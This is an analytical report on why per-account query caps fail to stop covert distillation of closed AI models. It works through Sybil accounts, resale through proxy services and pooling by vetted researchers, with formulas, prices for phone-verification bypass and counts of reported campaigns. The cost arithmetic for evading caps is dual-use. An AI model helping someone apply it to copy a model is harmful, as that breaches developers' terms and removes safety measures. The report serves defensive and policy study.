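# Multiple accounts, resale and researcher pooling: why per-identity query caps on AI models fail

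## What a query cap is and what it is meant to stop

A query cap is a limit on how many requests a customer may send to an AI model in a set period. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, which means that the weights (the numbers that training produced) stay on the company's servers and outsiders reach the model through a web page or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A query here means one request together with its answer, which company reports usually call an exchange. Developers cap queries mainly to share out computing capacity and keep bills under control. A cap can also be used to stop anyone from collecting enough answers to train a copy of the model, but it fails at this when several identities work together.

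### Distillation, and why the number of answers matters

Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires the other's abilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure for language models, in which someone collects prompts, a stronger model (the teacher) answers them, and a weaker model (the student) trains on the pairs. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns how to break a problem into steps. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. The worry is about outsiders who distil a company's models covertly and usually against the terms of use. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers,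 calls this adversarial distillation and warns that the copy may acquire the abilities without the safety measures.

The quality of a copy depends partly on how many answers the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) estimates the prediction error of the copy (the "student") from its size, the number of tokens (word fragments) it distils on, the size of the original model (the "teacher") and the number of tokens the teacher trained on. Past a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it. There is therefore no fixed number of answers at which copying starts to work.

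Estimates of the number of queries needed to distil a model differ by a factor of thousands. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences against distillation, assumes that an attacker can replicate a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars. Anthropic, by contrast, counted over 16 million exchanges across three campaigns it attributed to Chinese laboratories. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that those exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the set of worked solutions on which DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of the tokens from the exchanges would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be 8 to 21 times as large, or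 roughly one order of magnitude.

Lambert's range implies about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so a data set the size of R1's would take roughly 256,000 to 683,000 exchanges. A million answers is therefore a sensible round number for a serious attempt at a broad copy, although it isn't a measured threshold.

### Rate limits, caps and lifetime budgets

Developers tend to use "rate limit" for every kind of restriction, although the differences matter a good deal for model copying. A rate limit in the narrow sense restricts queries per minute, a cap restricts them per day or per month, and a lifetime budget is a total that never refills.

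OpenAI gives three reasons for rate limits in its *Rate limits* documentation: to stop anyone flooding the service, to give every customer fair access, and to manage the load on its machines. Google lists similar reasons for its Gemini API: fair usage, protection against abuse, and system performance. Neither company mentions copying a model, though "abuse" could cover it. Researchers, however, count these limits as a defence against distillation. Libon and colleagues name usage quotas and rate limits among the things that bound an attacker's query budget, along with money and the attacker's skill at getting round the restrictions.

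Per-minute limits on their own barely slow down someone copying a model. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 4,000 requests a minute as the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, a customer could send a million requests in just over four hours. The limit on output, 400,000 tokens a minute, is more restrictive when answers are long. At 10,000 tokens per answer, it allows 40 answers a minute, and a million answers would take a little over 17 days.

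The monthly spending cap would stop most small customers first. Anthropic sets it at $500 for its Start tier, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale, with individually arranged limits above that. The few thousand queries in *DistillGuard* cost tens of dollars, or about one cent each. At that price, the Start cap allows 50,000 queries a month and the Scale cap allows 20 million. Long answers from a frontier model cost much more. At ten cents each, the caps allow 5,000 and 2 million queries, and the Scale cap still covers the whole data set.

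Spending caps also rise as customers spend more. OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers automatically, and a customer who has paid $1,000 in total may use up to $200,000 a month. This makes sense for billing, where the risk is an unpaid invoice or a runaway program, but it weakens the caps as a barrier to copying because the heaviest buyers get the highest limits. Low starting limits do guard against abuse. Anthropic may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it says is part of how it prevents fraud.

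A daily or monthly cap can slow copying if the developer sets it low and keeps it low, but the allowance renews, so a patient copier can wait and continue. Only a lifetime budget limits the total number of queries. The commercial limits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish all renew, because businesses want customers to keep buying. A programme that gives a researcher access for one study has no such reason to renew the allowance.

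### What a cap attaches to

Every cap limits queries per some unit, which could be a login, a payment method, a person, an organisation or a project. These units often don't match one to one. For example, one person can have several logins, and five thousand employees can work under one organisation and one company card.

- OpenAI sets its limits for organisations and for projects within them, and states that it does not set them for users.
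- Anthropic sets them for organisations, which may divide their allowance among internal workspaces.
- Mistral, a French developer, applies its limits to workspaces, according to its *Usage limits* page, and includes a monthly ceiling on tokens.
- Google counts by project for the Gemini API, whichever key sends the request, but decides a project's tier mostly from the spending of the billing account behind it.

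At Google, a "project" is a container for settings and billing, not a piece of research. A reply to Hardev_Sra in *Are the Gemini API limits per project/account or per key?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, recommends that a customer with different use cases create separate projects, each with its own quota. This advice is harmless for someone running two apps, but it means Google can't tell from a per-project request quota how much one customer receives in total.

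None of these four companies counts API use per person. Some leave per-user limits to their customers. Google's *Rate limits and quotas*, for its Firebase app platform, describes limits that an app's builder can set for each user on top of the project's own quota, and OpenAI recommends that its customers do something similar. But these limits apply to the app's users, and the account holder decides whether to set them.

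In this report, "identity" means whichever unit the developer counts queries by. A per-identity cap limits how many queries one identity may send in a set period.

### Two settings: paying customers and vetted researchers

Query caps usually apply to commercial access, where anyone in a permitted country with a means of payment can open an account. The developer knows roughly what the sign-up form and payment reveal about the customer. Quick sign-up is part of the product, so the developer often has little evidence of who is behind a capped account.

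The other setting is a programme for vetted researchers, who are outsiders that the developer, or a body running the programme, has checked and given special access. Identity is reliable here because the programme knows each person's name and employer, and usually what they want to study. Some programmes could also place the work inside an enclave, a controlled computing environment where outsiders can use the model but take out only a limited amount. A researcher in an enclave might run a great many queries, but answers that never leave it are of little use for copying the model elsewhere, so it makes sense to cap the number of answers exported.

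The two settings overlap in security research programmes, which Anthropic names, along with educational accounts and startup organisations, as the pathways people most commonly exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. But fraud by people posing as researchers is a different problem from real researchers sharing what they lawfully obtained.

### A limit on each identity is not a limit on the union

In both settings the cap limits what each identity receives, but copying depends on the combined set of answers that cooperating identities collect. A student model trains just as well on answers pooled from sixty accounts as on the same answers from one.

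The number of identities that a copier needs follows from a division:

k = N / (cT), rounded up,

where N is the number of answers wanted, c the daily cap, T the number of days available and k the number of identities. Suppose someone wants 1,000,000 answers in 30 days under a cap of 500 a day. One identity yields 500 × 30 = 15,000 answers. A million divided by 15,000 is 66.7, so the copier needs 67 identities. The N in this example is stipulated, and the answer moves in proportion to it.

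| Answers wanted (N) | Daily cap (c) | Days (T) | Identities needed (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 30 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 30 | 67 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 30 | 667 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 180 | 12 |
| 16,000,000 | 500 | 30 | 1,067 |

The cap does nothing at the scale *DistillGuard* considers, a few thousand queries, because one identity can collect them in ten days. For larger N, the developer can raise k by cutting c, but a tenfold cut raises k only tenfold and takes away nine tenths of every honest customer's allowance. Because the allowance refills, a copier who waits longer needs fewer identities. A single identity would reach a million answers in 2,000 days, about five and a half years, though that is far too slow for a company chasing a competitor's latest model. With a lifetime budget of 15,000 answers per identity, k stays at 67 however long the copier waits.

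The formula is an idealisation that assumes every identity uses its full allowance daily, the developer bans none of them, and the answers don't needlessly repeat each other. The last assumption requires a large supply of good prompts, which are expensive to produce in bulk, and a query cap doesn't control that expense. Libon and colleagues therefore separate the query budget, the total number of calls to the model, from the data budget, the number of distinct prompts available. A copier with more queries than prompts can ask the same thing several times and keep the best answer, which has some value, but 67 identities with a poor stock of prompts won't get the full benefit of a million answers.

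There is also a formal argument that only the total matters. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, model a distiller with K accounts that send T queries each. (Their T counts queries per account, so it corresponds to cT above.) They bound the gap between the student's average error on the collected answers and its expected error on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

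2R(KT) + B √( log(1/δ) / (2KT) ),

where R(KT) measures how easily the student's class of models can fit random noise in a sample of size KT, and B is the largest possible loss on one example. For many kinds of model both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√(KT). The number of accounts enters only through the product, so 67 accounts with 15,000 answers each are worth the same as one account with 1,005,000. The proof covers a simplified case in which the model produces samples without any prompt, and the samples have to be independent of each other.

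Diao and colleagues then target the assumption that answers to different accounts are independent. In their simplest scheme, the developer reuses the same random seed for the t-th answer in every account. Each customer still gets normal, varied answers, but every account gets the same ones, so K accounts together are no more useful than one. The bound worsens by a factor of √K, about 8 for 67 accounts. With real prompts, the effect depends on the size of the space of relevant queries. The scheme is still a useful illustration of how a developer can limit what accounts gain by pooling their answers without reducing any individual allowance.

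The distinction between what one user can extract and what a group can extract together predates current models. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) examines whether any set of k clients could jointly reconstruct a decision tree, a small classifier that companies rented out by the query, to a given accuracy. A per-user query count can answer that only for k = 1. For larger groups, the monitor has to combine query histories, and checking every group is impractical because 1,000 users form 499,500 pairs alone. The paper instead uses a shortcut that builds up the most informed group one user at a time.

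They could at least assume that one provider held all the histories. Today several companies may serve the same model. A customer can reach GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services, as CNAS notes, and each company sees only part of a campaign spread across all three. MeriTalk reports that US security agencies have described Chinese companies distributing their activity in this way across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators. Where the hosts count queries separately, even an organisation that uses its real name may have several caps, and the c in the formula is their sum.

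### Three ways to assemble the union

An operator can mislead a developer about its number of customers by running Sybil accounts, which look independent but all belong to that operator.

A reseller can buy access and pass it on, or sell the transcripts afterwards. If the developer has not agreed to this, the reseller is deceiving it about who ends up with the answers, even if the account holder is real. A proxy service, which forwards customers' requests through accounts it controls, often deceives the developer about numbers as well.

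Several vetted researchers, each a real person with separate authorisation, can pool the answers they obtained under their own caps. They don't lie about who they are or how many of them there are. Any deception would be about what they plan to do with the answers, and if the programme's rules don't cover sharing, they may not be deceiving anyone.

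## Many accounts under one operator

The word "Sybil" entered computer science with John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files or do work for one another. These networks use redundancy to guard against bad machines. A user might keep copies of a file on five strangers' computers so that no single stranger can destroy it, but the extra copies give no protection if the five strangers are really one machine using five names. Douceur argued that participants can't reliably detect this unless a trusted authority vouches that each name belongs to a separate party.

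### Douceur's argument

A participant can learn about the others from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from participants it has already accepted. Douceur shows that in a large network, neither its own tests nor the word of accepted participants can replace the authority.

Two strangers can prove they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, so the tests have to measure resources. Douceur describes tests of communication (answer within a short window), storage (hold a large block of incompressible data and produce excerpts on demand) and computation. In the computational test, the challenger sends a random number y, and the stranger must find x and z such that a secure hash of x, y and z concatenated ends in n zero bits. Finding a solution takes work proportional to 2^(n−1), while checking it takes constant time.

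Any such test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can hold ρ identities. This limit holds only if the challenger tests everyone at the same moment. If the tests come one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass them under any number of names. Storage tests partly avoid the problem because the challenger can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data, but then test data takes up most of every honest participant's disk.

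Vouching has the same weakness. Suppose a network accepts any newcomer for whom q existing members vouch. An attacker who holds q identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. If the honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can pass the tests of each group of q members at a different time, using a new identity for each group. With |C| honest members, the attacker obtains |C|/q identities, rounded down. If there are 1,000 honest members and a newcomer needs ten vouchers, a single weak machine can hold 100 identities.

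These proofs rest on assumptions that favor the defender. Every message reaches every participant within a fixed time, nobody can flood the network, and no attacker can break standard cryptography. Douceur excludes physical links between participants because he thinks such a link would itself be a form of centrally supplied identification. To keep Sybil identities out, participants would need nearly equal resources, and they would have to test all identities simultaneously across the whole system and require more vouchers for each identity than there are bad participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

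An AI developer owns its servers and decides who gets an account, so it is better placed than a peer-to-peer network, and the impossibility result doesn't apply to it directly. But it can count queries centrally without knowing who its customers are. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity. Douceur offers no method for ensuring this, and according to the survey it takes a manual or in-person process, which is slow and expensive at scale. Ordinary sign-up usually involves no such process. The developer treats a new email address, phone number or bank card as a new customer, so it relies on email providers, phone carriers and card issuers, who have no duty to limit each person to one address, number or card. Douceur calls this implicit certification and warns that apparently unrelated changes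 elsewhere can undermine it.

His results on testing also apply here. If a student can afford to pass a sign-up check once, a company with 10,000 times the student's budget can afford to pass it 10,000 times. The developer also checks each account at a different time, so an operator may be able to reuse whatever it used to pass the last check.

### What Anthropic counted in 2026

Anthropic published counts of fraudulent accounts in February 2026 and again in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Between those dates, it sent two US senators a letter about Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company. The letter's figures here come from a Reuters report, Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The values in the last column below are calculated from Anthropic's figures, but Anthropic did not publish them.

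| Disclosure and campaign | Queries | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not given | – |
| June letter: Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| September: Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
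| September: Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | not given | 92 | – |
| September: Moonshot, one episode of relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| September: Moonshot, May to July | over 23 million | not given | 92 | – |
| September: Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| September: Zhipu, one pipeline in June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280, if these accounts sent them all |
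| September: Zhipu, June and July | over 3.4 million | not given | 17 | – |
| September: DeepSeek, July | over 12.1 million | not given | 14 | – |

Several periods overlap, so adding up the rows would count some queries twice. For example, the June letter and the September total for Alibaba both cover the five weeks from 1 May to 5 June. If both were counted the same way, at least 122 million of the 151 million queries came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter's figures. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

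Query rates per account are especially uncertain for Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. It rotated through 273 accounts to extract Claude's reasoning, and 770,609 exchanges passed through the step that cleaned up the results. Anthropic also attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in a ten-day period. Spread over 273 accounts and ten days, these totals would come to about 280 and 1,100 exchanges per account per day. But Anthropic doesn't tie all these exchanges to the 273 accounts, so neither rate is reliable.

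If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 queries a day, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts could have sent 350,000 queries on the peak day, about 12% of the 3 million they actually sent. To send all 3 million, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts, or 26,500 more. That would have been a real obstacle, but hardly a prohibitive one for an operator that had almost 25,000 accounts, according to the June letter. In February, Anthropic had already described a single proxy network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

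The same cap of 100 queries a day would not have limited other campaigns. Accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about six queries a day, and those in Xiaomi's campaign about 13. Even in the June campaign, the largest Anthropic had seen by then, accounts averaged 26.

These averages could be misleading because they assume that every account was active every day. If the average account in the June letter survived for only nine of the 45 days, it sent 128 queries on each of those days, and the cap would have had some effect. Usage may also have varied a lot between accounts. In February, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each, compared with 667 for the three campaigns together. Moonshot and Xiaomi also went through proxy services, whose accounts can carry traffic for several customers. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts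 were also forwarding requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A cap applies to everything an account sends, so the accounts may have been closer to it than one customer's share suggests.

The total number of queries per account is more reliable than the daily rate because it requires no assumption about how long accounts survived. It was about 667 in the February campaigns and 1,152 in the June letter.

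Applying the cap to organisations instead of logins, as Anthropic does for its API limits, doesn't solve the problem, because an operator who can create many accounts can evidently create many organisations too. In an unrelated case in the September report, a Chinese studio used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, and Anthropic says it banned a "fleet of throwaway organizations" along with the studio's other accounts.

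### How far to trust the counts

All these numbers come from Anthropic. It says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. But outsiders can't check the number of accounts from what it has published. That number is also partly a judgement, since someone has to decide that 25,000 separate sign-ups belong to one operator, and it could be too high or too low.

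Anthropic also benefits from reporting large numbers. It sent the June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026), the letter asked Congress to close loopholes in chip export rules and penalise the laboratories responsible.

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry said accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures. In July, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology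 to build its flagship model, China had replied that its AI sector progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* gives a fuller rebuttal. It quotes Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry, that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that Anthropic wanted to distract from its own misuse of data. The newspaper points to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over the use of their books. Tian has an interest in the dispute, because Anthropic's September report accuses SenseTime of training on purchased Claude transcripts. The payment is fair to raise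 when questioning Anthropic's standing to complain, but it has no bearing on how many accounts Alibaba ran, and none of these replies disputes a particular number.

Some outside evidence supports the general picture. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Çinli AI şirketlerine ağır suçlama*, a Turkish news report, reports that three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of systematically collecting the outputs of American models. OpenAI had said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on its data. American AI companies and the US government share threat intelligence, though, so the agencies may be relying partly on the same evidence as the companies.

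Writers who studied the market from the buyers' side provide more independent evidence. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, by Zilan Qian, describes services that sell Claude access to people in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, draws on her work and describes suppliers who register or acquire Anthropic accounts in bulk for customers that include professors, students and hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic study, also finds a substantial market for unofficial APIs. These sources make it hard to doubt that large pools of accounts exist, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts for any one laboratory.

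### The identity cost per query

Because developers ban accounts, an operator has to keep buying new ones. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. A cap therefore makes the operator's queries more expensive without limiting their number.

Let p be the price of one account, c the daily cap and L the number of days the account survives. The account yields at most cL queries, so the identity cost per query is

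p / (cL),

and N queries require N/(cL) accounts at a total cost of Np/(cL). This comes on top of whatever the developer charges for the queries.

An account that is capped at 100 queries a day and lasts ten days yields 1,000 queries, so 16 million queries require 16,000 accounts. At $5 per account, the accounts cost $80,000 in total, which adds half a cent to each query. At $200 per account, they cost $3.2 million, or 20 cents a query. To finish in 30 days, the operator needs about 5,334 accounts running at any moment and has to replace each of them twice.

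The cap and lifetime in this example are assumed, but their product of 1,000 queries per account is realistic, since it falls between the 667 in the February campaigns and the 1,152 in the June letter. If the accounts send fewer queries than the cap allows, the actual number replaces c, and lowering the cap slightly has no effect.

Whether the identity cost deters anyone depends on the price of the queries. If a query costs u, the identity cost doubles the bill when p = ucL. For an account that yields 1,000 queries, that means an account price of $10 if a query costs one cent and $100 if it costs ten cents. With ten-cent queries, a $5 account adds 5% to the bill, and a $200 account triples it.

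### What accounts sell for

Most online platforms verify a new user by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors openly sell ways to pass this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduces an index that tracks these vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. In the table below, these prices replace the stipulated p, with c = 100 and L = 10 as before. The last two columns are again calculated from these values.

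| Price of one account (p) | Basis | Identity cost per query | Cost for 16 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | Text-message check, Russia | 0.008 cents | $1,280 |
| $0.10 | Text-message check, UK | 0.01 cents | $1,600 |
| $0.26 | Text-message check, US | 0.026 cents | $4,160 |
| $3.24 | Text-message check, Australia | 0.32 cents | $51,840 |
| $4.93 | Text-message check, Japan | 0.49 cents | $78,880 |
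| $5 | Stipulated | 0.5 cents | $80,000 |
| $200 | Stipulated | 20 cents | $3,200,000 |

The stipulated $5 is about what a phone check costs in Japan, the most expensive of these countries, and roughly 19 times the US price. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID requirements. Most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Even if all 5,380 had needed a Japanese phone number, the checks would have cost about $26,500.

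Under a cap of 100 queries a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 26,500 extra accounts. Phone checks for those accounts would have cost about $6,900 at the US price, or $131,000 at the Japanese price. If a query costs ten cents at official prices, the 3 million queries on the peak day alone would cost $300,000.

These figures cover only the phone check, and an AI account usually needs more. The buyer also needs an email address, which isn't much of an obstacle. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes the major email providers as lax about fraud and reports that the market for ready-made accounts has kept growing since 2024. A means of payment adds some cost. The phone checks also sometimes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the buyer has to pay for failed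 attempts, the US price of 26 cents rises to $1.24 per working number with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second.

Published summaries of the index also differ slightly on price. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) gives a typical price of less than 30 US cents, while the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, which lists OpenAI among the platforms covered, gives around 50 cents. The difference hardly matters here because even 50 cents would add only a twentieth of a cent to each query.

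Much of the difference between vendors comes from the type of number they sell. Some use physical SIM cards. Others use virtual numbers, which communications companies sell to businesses by the thousand and many platforms now block. Virtual numbers are an example of the unrelated changes Douceur warned about, because they broke the link between a phone number and a physical card even though the platforms relying on that link had changed nothing.

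Bulk buyers probably wouldn't push prices up much. Vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for the US and the UK. The Cambridge researchers found that prices rose before national elections, when demand from influence campaigns seems to increase, but only by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp.

An account can be worth more than it costs to open. According to a summary of Qian's work on the website devtake, suppliers register Anthropic accounts in bulk to collect $5 in free API credits. An operator who pays 26 cents for a phone check and receives $5 worth of queries is $4.74 ahead, before other costs. At ten cents per query, the credit buys only 50 queries, which is a tighter limit than a cap would impose, but the operator can open another account. The summary also mentions accounts that suppliers obtain for nothing by using stolen card details, which shifts the identity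 cost to the cardholder or the bank.

The $200 in the table is also the price of Anthropic's Max subscription, which suppliers divide among dozens of users, but most of that price pays for usage, so it overstates the cost of an identity. Retail prices on the grey market also suggest that identities are much cheaper. Uren reports that Chinese users pay 70 to 90 percent below official prices. For a query that officially costs ten cents, they pay one to three cents, which has to cover the seller's accounts as well as the usage. Sellers have other income, such as from selling customers' transcripts, so their costs could be somewhat higher than their prices, but they are unlikely to be paying 20 cents per query for accounts.

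### Why a lower cap hurts honest customers more

If a developer can't change p or L, it can still raise the identity cost by lowering c. To reach an identity cost of t per query, it needs a cap of

c = p / (Lt).

For accounts that survive ten days, the required caps are as follows.

| Price of one account (p) | Daily cap for an identity cost of 1 cent | Daily cap for an identity cost of 10 cents |
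|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| $4.93 | 49 | 4.9 |
| $200 | 2,000 | 200 |

A query cap is useful only when identities are expensive. At the US price of a phone check, adding ten cents to the cost of each query would require a cap of about one query every four days. Nobody could run a business under such a cap, and few people would bother to open an account. If an identity cost $200, a cap of 200 queries a day would add the same ten cents, and many individual customers could live with that limit.

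A copier can make up for a lower cap by adding identities, which honest customers can't do. If the cap drops from 100 queries a day to ten, a copier who wants 16 million queries has to buy 160,000 accounts instead of 16,000, which raises the cost of US phone checks from $4,160 to $41,600. Companies fare worse than individuals when the cap applies to the whole organisation. Even a cap of 860 queries a day, which Alibaba's accounts averaged at their peak, would allow each employee of a 5,000-person company about one query every six days.

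The cut does make copying harder than the bill suggests. With ten queries a day, finishing in 30 days means running more than 53,000 accounts at once, and each one gives the developer another chance to notice that they are connected. But accounts that send fewer queries may attract less attention and survive longer. An account that sends 860 queries a day and lasts 33 hours yields about as many answers as one that sends 26 a day and lasts 45 days. If L rises as c falls, the identity cost per query may not rise. How much L rises depends on what the developer looks for when it bans accounts.

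Some honest customers would probably respond to a low cap by opening second accounts or going to unofficial sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* attributes researchers' use of unofficial APIs to high prices and regional restrictions, and low caps seem likely to have a similar effect. Developers would then find it harder to tell copiers from honest customers, because both would run several accounts.

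Developers can avoid much of this harm by giving established customers higher caps, as the commercial tiers already do. But p/(cL) then differs between tiers, and a copier will look for the tier where it is lowest. If a trusted account costs ten times as much as an ordinary one but allows 100 times as many queries, and the developer bans both equally fast, each query through the trusted account costs a tenth as much. To remove that advantage, a developer that raises the cap a hundredfold for trusted customers has to make their accounts at least a hundred times as expensive to obtain, or ban the fraudulent ones much sooner.

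## Resold access and resold transcripts

An operator who runs Sybil accounts for their own use both holds the accounts and wants the answers. When access is resold, the customer who wants the answers sends requests through a reseller's accounts, so the developer's cap limits those accounts and not the customer.

Qian's article in ChinaTalk describes how a programmer in China can use Claude through a proxy service. The programmer pays the proxy in yuan and connects their software to its server instead of Anthropic's. The proxy forwards each request from abroad, as if it had originated there, and returns the answer. It knows roughly who is paying and can read every request and answer. Anthropic sees the request's text and the account the proxy used to send it. A cap limits that account's total traffic, but the proxy can send the programmer's next query through another account. Only the proxy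 could limit how much the programmer receives in total, and it earns more when they buy more.

NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists the routes that the three US agencies say six Chinese companies used to reach US models: the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, third-party aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user, proxy services, and premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share. The agencies aren't always careful with details. They include GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025. The routes do match what other writers describe.

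| Route | Who knows the end customer | What the cap limits |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud platform | The cloud company | The customer's cloud account |
| Authorised routing service | The routing service | The customer's own key, or the service's account |
| Unauthorised proxy service | The proxy, and sometimes only a smaller reseller | Each account in the proxy's pool |
| Shared subscription | Whoever shares it | The subscription |
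| Company that relays its customers' requests | That company | Each account it relays through |

### Cloud platforms and routing services

Someone who uses GPT-5.5 through Microsoft Azure or Claude through Amazon's Bedrock has a contract with the cloud company, which bills them and counts their queries. The cloud company, rather than the developer, has the customer's identity on record.

A routing service such as OpenRouter gives customers one connection to many companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* treats such a service as a documented channel if it discloses where it sends requests. When customers supply their own keys, the model's developer can count each customer's queries separately. When the service uses its own account, the developer sees one very large customer. A service with 10,000 customers who each send 20 queries a day needs an allowance of 200,000 queries a day. A copier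 who used a sixth of that allowance would collect a million answers in 30 days, but a cap low enough to stop the copier would put the service out of business.

The agencies describe aggregators that obscure user information "to avoid detection", which suggests bad intent. A service that removes its customers' details to protect their privacy would have the same effect on the developer's ability to count each customer's queries.

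Unauthorised resellers also get access through authorised platforms. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) covers research by the security company Okta into a proxy service called Poison Claude. According to its advertisements, the service pools accounts with free introductory credit, such as $100 from Amazon for Bedrock, and charges 5 to 15% of the official price. Selling $100 of credit at those rates brings in $5 to $15, so here too a reseller can earn more from the free credit than the account costs.

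### The market for proxy access

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to American models. Resellers like these advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment through WeChat or Alipay, and forward requests through foreign accounts.

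The building was first reported in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which gives the number as six of roughly 30 tenants and attributes it to one occupant. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* says tens of thousands of such businesses exist across the country, but it takes this from a South Korean newspaper that relied at least partly on The Information. Both figures are thin evidence for the size of the market.

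Prices are easier to observe. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) ranks 49 proxy services by price, and the ten cheapest have median discounts of 94 to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard converts this into 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, which can't be right, because it would make the proxy far more expensive than Anthropic. The package costs 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage, so at about seven yuan to the dollar, each dollar spent buys around $55 of usage. Lenhard writes on a vendor's blog and may have picked striking examples, but Qian also found prices as low as a tenth of Anthropic's.

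Clever purchasing can't easily explain discounts this large. Either the queries cost the seller almost nothing, such as when the seller pays with free credit, stolen cards or flat-price subscriptions, or the customer is getting a different model instead of Claude.

Starting a proxy takes little technical skill. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) notes that most run on one of two open-source programs, which are legitimate tools for spreading requests over a pool of credentials. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that 11 of the 17 services it identified used one of these programs or a derivative. According to Willison, buyers want cheap tokens, a way around regional restrictions and, in some cases, data for distillation.

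According to ChinaTalk, almost nobody runs the whole supply chain. Account merchants sell to proxies, and some proxies sell wholesale to smaller resellers, who repackage the access for individuals. In that case even the proxy doesn't know the end customer, because its account is for the smaller reseller, just as the developer's account is for the proxy.

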